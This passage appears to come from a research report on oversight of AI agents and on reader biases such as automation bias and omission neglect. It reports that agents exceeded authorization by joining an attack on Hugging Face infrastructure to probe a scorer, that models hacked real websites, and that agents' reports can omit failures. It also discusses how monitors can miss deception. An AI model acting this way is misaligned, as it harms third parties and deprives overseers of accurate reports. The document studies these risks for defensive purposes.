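The best-supported conclusions are about particular events. For example, one agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). Readers can see from this quote that the agent recognised a limit on what it was allowed to do. It is less certain how many other agents recognised that limit, because the investigators searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

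The figure of 700 comes from AI labels, but the overall finding would hold even if some of them were wrong. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. If a fifth of the agents that Sol counted as joining hadn't done so, the share would still be above 70%. The investigators also had Hugging Face's own timeline of the attack.

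The conclusion about motives is weaker. Sol labelled 97 of 100 agents as interested in the scorer, but it also labelled 89 as interested in finding solutions to their tasks or other agents' records. It labelled the main motive as the scorer for about 60 agents and as solutions or records for about 30. The investigators think the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they didn't have time to inspect the labels in detail. Even so, they write in the summary at the front of the report that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer. A shorter summary could easily drop "seemed", which signals their uncertainty.

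Conclusions that something rarely or never happened depend most on the AI analysts, because people can check the cases the analysts find but not the ones they miss. For example, Sol's sweep for agents that considered alerting a person returned ten hits. The investigators judged that between three and six were real, and that none of those agents alerted anyone.

Suppose three transcripts contained serious attempts to deceive people, and a sweep had a 50% chance of catching each. It would miss all three one time in eight if its misses were independent, and more often if it consistently judged the same kind of behaviour acceptable. Wijk and colleagues say that their scans can't rule out much clearer examples, especially if there were only a few. OpenAI's researchers had a similar impression that agents rarely tried to hide from people, which adds slight support, but OpenAI was still running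 its own search for severe deception.

Readers outside OpenAI see even less of the original record. The investigators' private report included more than 100 verbatim passages of agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30, so they paraphrased others, sometimes without being sure what the original meant. They also had to finish the report away from OpenAI's offices, without access to the transcripts. In one episode, other agents pressed an agent to sacrifice its own task for the group, but the AI-written analysis didn't make clear whether anyone had confirmed that the agent did so. The investigators could no longer check, so they reported the uncertainty.

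### Routine monitoring at Anthropic

The investigators had a known incident, a list of seven questions and some time to dispute the AI analysts' findings. Routine monitoring, by contrast, has to find incidents nobody yet knows about. At Anthropic, as described earlier, automated review filters out nearly all the flagged transcripts before a person sees any. If a model at one of the automated stages interpreted an agent's behaviour too charitably, the case might never reach a person who could dispute that interpretation.

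The amount of material to review is also growing. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Wider coverage should catch more problems, but it also means people read a smaller share of the material unless the company adds reviewers.

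Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) understands part of the argument for keeping it at "low" to be that automated monitoring of transcripts would probably reveal a model that was behaving very badly. He doubts this, writing that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

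That is a fair reason to doubt that routine monitoring catches everything, although the later search did find the incidents. It is weaker evidence about how well AI analysts read transcripts, because there may have been nothing examining them at the time.

AI reviewers aren't always lenient. The Risk Report includes Claude's review of its arguments, and thezvi notes that Claude raised a concern he shares, that a company which knows what it will measure is likely to manage its models towards those measures. But Claude was reviewing an argument written by people, not an agent's first-person account that it might sympathise with.

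## Experiments on trust and unnoticed omissions in readers

A misleading report does little harm if its reader catches the problem. Experiments point to two reasons readers often miss it. One is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. The other is *omission neglect*, the failure to notice that relevant information is missing, or to allow for its absence. Psychologists studied both long before language models existed, and more recent experiments have tested readers of AI-written advice and summaries.

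### Following bad advice and missing unflagged problems

In a short review of the research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. An *error of commission* is following incorrect advice, for example when a researcher adopts a new training method that an agent wrongly recommended. An *error of omission* is missing a problem that the system didn't flag, for example when an automated reviewer approves code that trains on test data and the researcher doesn't check it herself. "Omission" here refers to the reader's mistake, not to something left out of a report.

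*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments available at the time and explained both errors through attention. Parasuraman and Manzey use *complacency* for people's tendency to monitor an automated system less closely when they have other tasks to do by hand. It affects both novices and experts, and simple practice doesn't cure it. A researcher who supervises a dozen agents while writing her own code is in much the same position as an operator with several tasks.

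Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use the terms slightly differently in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, associating automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice. Their experiment examined the first failure after a long run of correct operation, a situation a reader could realistically face after fifty sound reports.

Automation bias has no general rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks, and says the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable.

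### Clinicians who received wrong answers

Medicine has supplied much of the recent evidence, because researchers can give doctors cases with known answers and control which advice is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

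| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. But the gap between the columns reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and any help from correct ones. The product was also fictional, and its suggestions were wrong 30% of the time after the first ten cases, so these figures don't show how often radiologists make mistakes with a real system.

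The advice in that experiment was a single rating. Language models give advice in fluent prose, which might be more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers before and after they saw a language model's answer, in 736 case-responses. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time, though this figure is fairly uncertain (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%). Physicians kept their correct answer much less often when the model's wrong answer had a supporting citation (35%, against 92% without one).

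Advice can still help on balance at these rates. Let $A$ be the share of cases in which only the model is right at first, and $B$ the share in which only the physician is. If other cases don't change, the change in the physician's accuracy is

$$\Delta = 0.643A - 0.354B$$

If $A$ is 20% and $B$ is 5%, accuracy rises by about 11 percentage points. The advice helps as long as the model is right in more than about 36% of the cases where only one of the two, physician or model, is right. So a physician who is often misled by a good model may still be more accurate with it than without it.

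Their own judgment protects researchers less when they read an agent's report. The physicians had already answered each case, so they could see that the model disagreed with them. A researcher who reads that accuracy rose by 3 points usually has no figure of her own to compare with it.

A randomized trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), described in *Trust or Verify?*, tested how errors in ChatGPT-4o's advice affected physicians' diagnoses. The physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model, according to the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Those exposed to erroneous recommendations made worse diagnoses than those whose recommendations were free of errors. Because both groups had access to AI advice, the comparison isolates the effect of the errors better than a comparison with physicians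 who had no AI. The result also suggests that training and a choice about using AI aren't enough to protect people from its errors.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), and incorrect advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved unaided. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. That last finding is worrying for readers of agents' reports, since verifying a report may mean searching a log of millions of tokens.

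People may not trust AI more than other advisers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. Some automation bias could therefore be ordinary deference to advice, and a colleague's confident summary might mislead a researcher as easily as an AI's.

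Readers can also rely on AI too little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. A warning that made readers distrust every report could similarly reduce the benefit of AI, because they would redo sound work.

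There is less experimental evidence on errors of omission than on errors of commission. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites a result in which incorrect prompts from older detection software led people to miss cancers they had found without it, because the software had directed their attention elsewhere. A summary that highlights a good average could plausibly lead a researcher to miss the two bad datasets they would have spotted in a plain table of results.

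### Review summaries and purchase choices

The clinicians could examine each case themselves. A study at the University of California, San Diego is closer to the situation of someone who reads only a summary. Seventy people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI-written summaries of those reviews, then said whether they would buy each product (UC San Diego, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*). Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that they said they would buy 83.7% of the time after reading summaries and 52.3% of the time after reading the originals. People who read the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

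The abstract of the published paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, says that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary. The difference was actually about 32 percentage points, a relative increase of 60%. More importantly, the abstract doesn't mention that the summaries were atypical. The researchers told the paper's peer reviewers that they had chosen summaries that wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

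In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), four models summarized 1,000 reviews of electronics. Only about 4% of each model's summaries changed a neutral or negative review to a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral.

If 4% of summaries raised the share of people willing to buy by 32 percentage points and the rest had no effect, the average increase would be about 1.3 points. Summaries that toned down praise could cancel that increase. Two models added later changed the tone of reviews more often than most of the original four, so 4% may be too low for them. The experiment shows that a badly distorted summary can change decisions, but not that AI summaries generally make people buy more.

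Someone who read only the abstract would probably come away with the broader claim, which is also roughly the claim in the Live Science headline. The missing caveat is about how the researchers chose their examples, and a reader would have no reason to suspect it existed.

The researchers report a chi-squared value of 78 for the difference in purchases, but for this kind of comparison the value can't exceed the number of answers, so the 70 participants must each have judged several products. If the two groups were equal in size, the reported percentages would imply roughly 700 answers, or about ten per person. A standard chi-squared test treats all of these answers as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Even so, it would be surprising if a difference this large were just chance.

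One peer reviewer objected that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison. Without them, it can't show whether AI summaries distort reviews more than people's summaries do, or separate the effect of trust in AI from the effect of the text itself. A positive summary of a negative review would probably mislead shoppers whoever wrote it, since the shoppers couldn't see the original. A researcher who depends on summaries can be misled in much the same way, whether the cause is trust in AI or the text.

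### Why people overlook what is missing

People mostly judge from the information in front of them. A reader can ask whether an average in a report is large enough to matter, but if the report leaves out a crashed run, it takes knowledge and effort to think of asking about one. She may also assume that what she has read is representative of what there is to know.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed how strong this tendency can be. A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. They gave people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem, with a final branch for "all other problems". People estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch. Other people did the same with a tree that lacked three of the named branches.

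People who saw the full tree assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Based on this group's estimates for the three branches missing from the shorter tree, people who saw the shorter tree should have assigned about 47% to that category, but they assigned only about 14%. Professional car mechanics were also insensitive to missing branches, although they surely knew about the causes that weren't listed.

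Part of this effect may come from how people interpreted the branches. Hirt and Castellan argued in a 1988 paper that people can fit a missing cause under one of the remaining branches. Someone who doesn't see a branch for vandalism might count a vandal's damage to the fuel line as a fuel problem. In that case the final branch shouldn't grow by the full amount, and the experiment overstates how much people overlooked. This objection explains less of the effect when the missing causes don't clearly fit under any remaining branch.

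From the 1990s onwards, David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and colleagues found that consumers often form strong opinions of a product from a few favourable details, as if the missing details didn't matter. People's judgements of a briefly described item were more moderate when something made the gaps noticeable, such as having seen a similar item described in more detail. These experiments mostly used short product descriptions and ratings with nothing at stake. They are good evidence that people can adjust for missing information once they notice it, but they don't measure how often people do so when making important decisions.

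Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, ran a larger experiment on how people feel about incomplete information. They had 1,261 Americans read about a school whose water supply was running out and recommend either merging it with another school or keeping it separate. The control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. The others read the neutral fact and the three arguments for only one side.

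In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the arguments for merging and about 23% of those who had read only the arguments against it. Yet people with one-sided information rated their information just as adequate as the control group rated theirs, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also slightly more confident in their recommendation (71 versus 65 on a 100-point scale).

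The equal ratings of adequacy are less surprising given that the scale covered whether the information was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy, as well as whether there was enough of it. The one-sided article contained true statements from the same scenario, so it may have deserved the same rating on most of those points. The higher confidence is more informative. Three arguments for one side would justify confidence if they were a fair sample of all the arguments, and people seem to have assumed that they were.

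Gehlbach and colleagues also let some participants read the missing arguments, and expected them to stick with their first recommendation. Around two thirds did, but the rest changed their minds, and the group as a whole ended up recommending a merger about as often as the control group. Their confidence fell from 71 to 67. The failed prediction is encouraging because it suggests that an omission need not do lasting damage if readers get the missing facts in time.

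The team reports similar results from its own earlier experiment. Both experiments used the same hypothetical school, a topic on which few participants could have had expertise, and participants couldn't look for more information before their first recommendation. When asked, they rated their curiosity to read a second article at 70 out of 100 on average, so some might have looked for one if the decision had been real.

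### How the two failures combine

A researcher can check a false claim in a report, such as the claim that accuracy rose on all five datasets in the invented training experiment. She may still accept it without checking, especially if it is plausible, but reading it could prompt her to check. If the report omits the crashed run, it contains no mention of that run to prompt her.

Checking what a report says can make its omissions more dangerous. Suppose the researcher verifies the sentence "Average accuracy rose from 71% to 74%." Both numbers match the logs, so she concludes that the agent is reliable and checks the next report less carefully. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build radiologists' trust before introducing errors. A series of accurate but incomplete reports could build trust similarly, and the reader would never learn that some had left out something important.

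The right response to silence depends on how often the agent reports a problem when there is one. Let $p$ be the share of experiments with a crashed run and $c$ the share of crashes that reports mention. If reports never invent crashes, the probability of a crash when the report doesn't mention one is

$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

Suppose 20% of experiments have a crashed run. If reports mention 90% of crashes, a report that mentions no crash still has a 2.4% chance of omitting one. The chance rises to 11% if reports mention half of crashes and to about 16% if they mention a quarter, not far below the 20% chance before reading the report. A reader with omission neglect treats the chance as zero in all three cases.

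To estimate $c$, a reader would have to find the crashes in a sample of logs and count how many the agent's reports mention. She can't estimate it by checking the claims in the reports.

### What these samples can say about AI researchers

None of these experiments tested AI researchers reading agents' reports. The participants were shoppers, members of the public, mechanics, radiologists and other clinicians, and the error rates come from tasks designed to include many errors. The 20% success rate among inexperienced radiologists is therefore not an estimate of how often an AI researcher would spot a bad result.

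The clinicians are the closest match, because they used professional knowledge to judge technical advice. But most of them worked from a case description or an image and needed to give one answer. A researcher should have an advantage, because she can open the logs, rerun an experiment or ask the agent a question, and she often knows the usual faults of experiments like hers.

Other differences make errors harder for her to catch. The source record contains far more to check than a mammogram or a case description, and she may have many reports waiting. She usually hasn't worked out her own answer first. She also gets much less practice at spotting errors from an agent that is wrong in 1 report out of 50 than from a test in which 12 suggestions out of 40 are wrong.

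The results from shoppers and from people who read about the school are a weaker guide to how experts judge evidence, but they show how a one-sided text can affect a reader who has no other source. A research lead who reads only a weekly digest on an unfamiliar project may be in nearly that position. Automation bias and omission neglect appear across very different groups, including professionals, so it is reasonable to expect them among AI researchers, though the size of the effects is unknown.

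In a simple, direct experiment, researchers would read agents' reports on a set of projects, with the logs one click away, and decide whether to continue each project. Some reports would contain a false claim, some would leave out an important caveat and the rest would be sound. The main results would be how often participants opened the logs, what they found there and whether they made the right decision. Most of the reports would have to be sound to reflect ordinary work, so the experiment would need many participants or several weeks to run.

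### Remedies for readers

A general warning that AI makes mistakes is easy to give but probably not much use. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had already been trained in AI. A general warning also doesn't identify which report is wrong. A warning about a specific gap, such as "this report doesn't state the number of random seeds", gives the reader something to look for.

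According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw a biased response from a language model. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from about 7 to nearly 7,000, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the study is useful mainly as a sign that a visible explanation isn't a reliable safeguard. An explanation that points to one line of a results file is probably more useful than three paragraphs of argument, because the reader can check it in seconds.

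*Trusting the Tool* reports better results when people have to decide for themselves before they see the AI's recommendation. This gives them an answer to compare with the advice. A researcher could look at the raw table of results and write down her own conclusion before opening the agent's report. Doing this for every report would use up the time that summaries save, so it makes most sense before expensive decisions, such as starting a large training run.

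A quicker version is to list the necessary facts before reading. In *Debiasing Omission Neglect* (2006), Kardes and colleagues found that people judged products less extremely if they first considered which criteria mattered. For a training experiment, the list might be:

- how many runs the agent started and how many finished
- how many random seeds it used
- which datasets got worse
- what it compared the method with, and whether both had the same amount of tuning
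- what it changed after seeing the first results

The invented report omits the second run. With this list, the researcher can notice that the report doesn't give the number of runs, even without suspecting a crash.

But a checklist can also cause omission neglect. The fault tree was a kind of checklist, and people underestimated whatever it left out. Adding a last line for "anything else" may not help much, because the fault tree had one and people barely used it. A team could instead update its checklist whenever it finds an omission the list would have missed.

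Expertise helps, but not enough to be relied on. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating in most cases where the suggestion was wrong. The mechanics in the fault-tree experiment had relevant knowledge but failed to use it. An expert reader is probably most useful when she also has a list or an answer she has already reached herself, since both give her a reason to use what she knows.

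A second account can supply the missing facts. Participants in the school experiment changed their recommendations after reading the other half of the arguments, and consumers became more cautious when they could compare a brief description with a fuller one. But a second AI summary may well omit the same facts as the first, and two matching summaries could make a reader more confident without giving her any new information.

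The second account should therefore come from a different source where possible. A simple program could count the runs in the logs and put the total beside the report. In the invented experiment, it would count two runs started, while the report described only one. The researcher would see the mismatch and could investigate it, even if she had never thought to ask about crashes.

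## What people learn from AI explanations and summaries

A researcher has to know that random seeds matter to notice that a report leaves out how many were used. People usually learn this by writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks. If agents do this work and then explain it, researchers will learn only what they can from the explanations.

Experiments on this question measure three different outcomes. Suppose an agent writes the training code for the invented experiment and explains it to the researcher. She may *finish the task* by approving code that works. She may *feel that she understands* the code, which experimenters measure by asking her. She may also be able to *work unaided*, which means predicting what a change to the code would do, explaining why a run crashed or repairing a fault without asking the agent. She needs this last ability when the agent is wrong, but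 she can finish the task and feel confident without it.

### Learning a programming library with an AI assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured both speed and unaided ability. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the research. They recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had used Python at least once a week for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for asynchronous code. The participants had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and were given a problem description, some starter code and a short explanation of the concepts. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the correct solution if asked. All the participants knew a quiz would follow but were encouraged to work as fast as possible.

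Participants had no access to AI during the quiz, which had 14 questions according to DevClass (2026). Most questions tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, the skills a person needs to check AI-written code.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Anthropic describes the quiz scores as 17% lower, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people practise skills, calls the result a 17% reduction. The gap is 17 percentage points, which is a relative reduction of about 25%.

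Studies of learning often report such gaps as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here the size of $d$ was 0.738, which implies a standard deviation of about 23 points. With 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 4 to 30 points. The assistant very probably lowered scores in this setting, but the experiment was too small to estimate the drop precisely.

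The largest gap was on the debugging questions. People without AI made more errors while coding, including errors about the Trio concepts that the quiz covered, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing these taught them to debug. People who handed all the coding to the assistant encountered few or no errors. Similarly, when an agent fixes a crash and leaves it out of its report, the researcher presumably misses both a warning about the experiment and a chance to learn how such experiments fail.

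The paper doesn't show that people using AI were slower, and its quiz covered only one library, Trio, a few minutes after people first used it. Soon after publication, Goedecke remarked in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber. Someone who needs Trio only once may be right not to learn it. Taking the assistant away is also a little artificial, since most developers would have one the next day. But developers who can't read the code without the assistant also can't check its work.

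### Asking for explanations and handing over the work

Results varied widely within the AI group, which the averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin used the screen recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns of behavior.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
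| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly what people scored without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Seeking explanations doesn't seem to have added much time, since the top 12 took about 23 minutes on average and the bottom 12 about 24.

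Anthropic says that the analysis doesn't establish a causal link between asking for explanations and scoring twice as high. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and better programmers, who would have scored well anyway, may be more likely to ask about concepts. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

The four people in the bottom row asked the assistant many questions, but they wanted it to solve their problems, and they were both the slowest and the lowest-scoring. A researcher who keeps asking an agent "Is this correct?" could spend a lot of time on its code without learning how the code works.

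Other trials found the same split. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised test taken without AI. The gains came mostly from people who used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access. The review also describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance. The decline occurred mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In all of these studies, however, participants chose what to ask for.

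In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned the kind of help that nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey received while practising mathematics: an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints and held back answers, or no AI. The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students who had practised without AI, but 17% lower on the exam. Those who had used the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam.

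This is better evidence that the kind of help matters, although the two chatbots differed in more than one way. Teachers had supplied the hint-giving version with correct solutions and common mistakes, so it was probably more accurate too. The hints prevented the harm but did not improve exam scores, despite a large gain during practice, so judging the tool by practice scores would have been badly misleading.

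### Explanations of unfamiliar code

A researcher who opens a file that an agent has already written is in a somewhat different situation from someone writing new code with an assistant. Nam, Macvean and colleagues (2024) came closer to the researcher's situation in *Using an LLM to Help With Code Understanding*, an experiment from before coding agents were common. They built a tool inside the code editor that explained highlighted code, described the functions it called, defined specialist terms and gave examples. Thirty-two people worked on unfamiliar code with the tool and with ordinary web search.

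Participants completed more of the work with the tool, but they weren't significantly faster and didn't understand the code significantly better. The tool used GPT-3.5, so its explanations were probably worse than a current model's. Even so, the result fits Shen and Tamkin's, in that help which gets people further through a task doesn't necessarily leave them knowing more.

Both experiments mainly concern help that is correct, or correct enough to finish the task. The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment could always produce the correct code, so even good help lowered quiz scores. A wrong explanation could do a different kind of harm, because the reader may learn something false. Someone who turns to an explanation because she doesn't understand the code has no answer of her own to compare it with, unlike the physicians in the previous section.

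Small errors would probably be the hardest to notice. A developer who learned Nomad's protocol from the description that said "version 3" instead of "below version 3" might repeat the error for months, because she would see nothing to contradict it until she read the code closely.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) reviews research suggesting that language models rely more on the code than on the documentation when they interpret a program. People who are new to a program may well do the opposite, because prose is easier to read. If so, a wrong explanation would mislead them more than it would mislead a model reviewing the same code.

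To measure what people learn from explanations, researchers could give developers the same unfamiliar program with a correct explanation, a subtly wrong one or none. They could then take the explanation away and ask the developers to predict the program's output and repair a fault. The group with no explanation is important because people given a wrong explanation might do worse than people who had to work the program out from the code.

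### AI summaries compared with web search

Most evidence on what people learn from summaries comes from outside programming. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. In most of them, people learned about an everyday topic from either a language model or the links in a Google search, then wrote advice for a friend.

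In the first experiment described in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,104 people used ChatGPT or Google for as long as they liked to learn how to plant a vegetable garden. Across the experiments, people who used AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into their advice and felt it was less their own. Their advice was shorter and more alike from person to person. Melumad also reports in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that the advice was less factual.

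In an experiment reported by infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 evaluators judged the advice without knowing how the writers had learned about the topic. They rated the advice based on AI as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

Melumad and Yun measured the feeling of having learned and something close to an ability to explain. They didn't give people a quiz with right answers, as Shen and Tamkin did, or test whether people could apply what they had learned. The length and originality of advice are imperfect measures of knowledge. Correct advice on planting tomatoes is bound to be fairly similar from one person to the next, and an odd idea would count as more original whether or not it worked. The evaluators' ratings help because short, generic advice could have been more useful, but the evaluators didn't find it so. With samples this large, though,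 even small differences would be statistically significant.

### Why a summary might teach less

Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people learn by finding sources, comparing them and working out how they fit together, and that a summary does this for them. Yun said in an NMSU press release, "AI systems don’t just find information, they pre-package it." He and Melumad ran several versions of the experiment to rule out other explanations.

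| Rival explanation | How they tested it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The summary contained less, or less varied, information | 1,979 people each typed one query and got the same facts, as a set of linked websites or as a summary | The difference remained |
| People treat ChatGPT and Google differently | Everyone used Google, with either ordinary results or its AI Overview | The difference remained |
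| Summary readers had no route to the sources | A chatbot gave live web links with its answers | People felt little urge to read further, and the difference remained |
| Nobody cared about the topic | People learned about topics that mattered to them personally | The difference remained |

The experiment with identical facts is the most useful for judging AI reports. It means that even if a summary were completely faithful and left nothing out, its readers might end up with shallower knowledge than people who had put the same facts together themselves. The omissions and false claims described in earlier sections would be additional problems.

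A few simpler explanations are harder to rule out. People spent less time with the summaries, which could by itself mean they learned less. An experiment that made both groups study for the same amount of time would help separate the effect of time from the effect of how they studied. People may also have learned more than they wrote down. Someone who has just read a neat list of tips might write a similar one even if she knew more, and people who felt little ownership of their advice may not have bothered to include everything they remembered. Hedrih points out that participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice.

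The result with live links is discouraging for research reports. Attaching logs to a summary lets readers check it, but they may not open the logs. A researcher about to spend thousands of dollars on a training run has more reason to look than a volunteer reading about gardening, so the finding may not fully apply to researchers.

Readers can't necessarily tell from how engaged they feel or how easy the work seems whether they have learned much. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported greater mental engagement but scored lower on tests than those who studied in traditional ways. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, found that students who researched a scientific question with a language model reported less mental effort than those who used a search engine, but explored it in less depth.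 In Melumad and Yun's experiments, however, people who used AI realised that they had learned less.

### Studies in which AI help improved learning

A fair amount of evidence also suggests that AI assistance can help people learn. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later.

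*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines randomized trials of AI in the training of health workers. Across 12 trials of learning aids based on language models, students who used the aids scored an average of 0.53 standard deviations higher on tests of theoretical knowledge (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.94). The reviewers rate the certainty of this finding as very low, and results varied widely between trials. The interval for the effect in a new setting runs from −0.81 to 1.88, so another course that adopted such an aid could plausibly see much higher or much lower scores.

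| Evidence | People | Difference from the comparison group, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, quiz on a new library | 52 | −0.74 |
| Trials of AI help followed by unaided work | 1,222 | −0.42 |
| Fan et al., knowledge gained while writing an essay | 117 | No detectable difference |
| Contractor and Reyes, supervised test | 211 | +0.27 |
| Language-model learning aids for health students | 955 | +0.53 |

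According to *The calculator analogy*, four large meta-analyses from 2025 also found positive effects overall, moderate to large in size, on achievement and knowledge. However, "achievement" can include work that students did with the AI's help, which can improve even when they don't learn more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that in a trial by Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT significantly improved participants' essays, but the experiment detected no difference in what they had learned or could apply elsewhere. They also checked their own progress less.

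Different outcome measures can't explain all of the disagreement, since Contractor and Reyes did test people without AI. The instructions may explain some of it. Shen and Tamkin encouraged speed, as many employers do, whereas medical students use a learning aid to learn, and a student with an upcoming exam has a reason to ask why an answer is right.

The comparison group probably matters at least as much. Shen and Tamkin compared AI users with people who wrote all the code themselves, and Melumad and Yun compared them with people who searched several websites. In both cases AI replaced an activity from which people learn a lot. *ReLay* (2026) compared AI with a more passive activity, reading fixed plain-language summaries written by humans. Its fifty participants tried both, and they understood more with the AI system, which was interactive and both wrote summaries and answered questions.

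The data give little support to the natural interpretation that the conversation made participants more active readers. Those who sent more or longer messages didn't gain significantly more, although with 50 participants the study could have missed a modest link. The AI summaries were also shorter than the human ones, which might have helped by itself.

Whether agents' explanations increase or reduce what a researcher knows depends on what she would do without them. If she would have written the training code herself, she will probably learn less by reading about it. If she would have approved the code after a glance at the test results, even a short explanation could teach her something. Without explanations, she would realistically know nothing about much of the code that agents write. The loss of knowledge matters most for code she would once have written herself and now only approves,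 such as the evaluation script used to judge whether a method counts as a success.

### Experts and retention over months

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a student, a junior developer or a member of the public, so it isn't clear how the results apply to experienced researchers. Experts already know many of the concepts an explanation relies on, so they may learn more from a short one and notice sooner when it makes no sense. Nam and colleagues found that students and professionals used their tool differently and benefited from it to different degrees.

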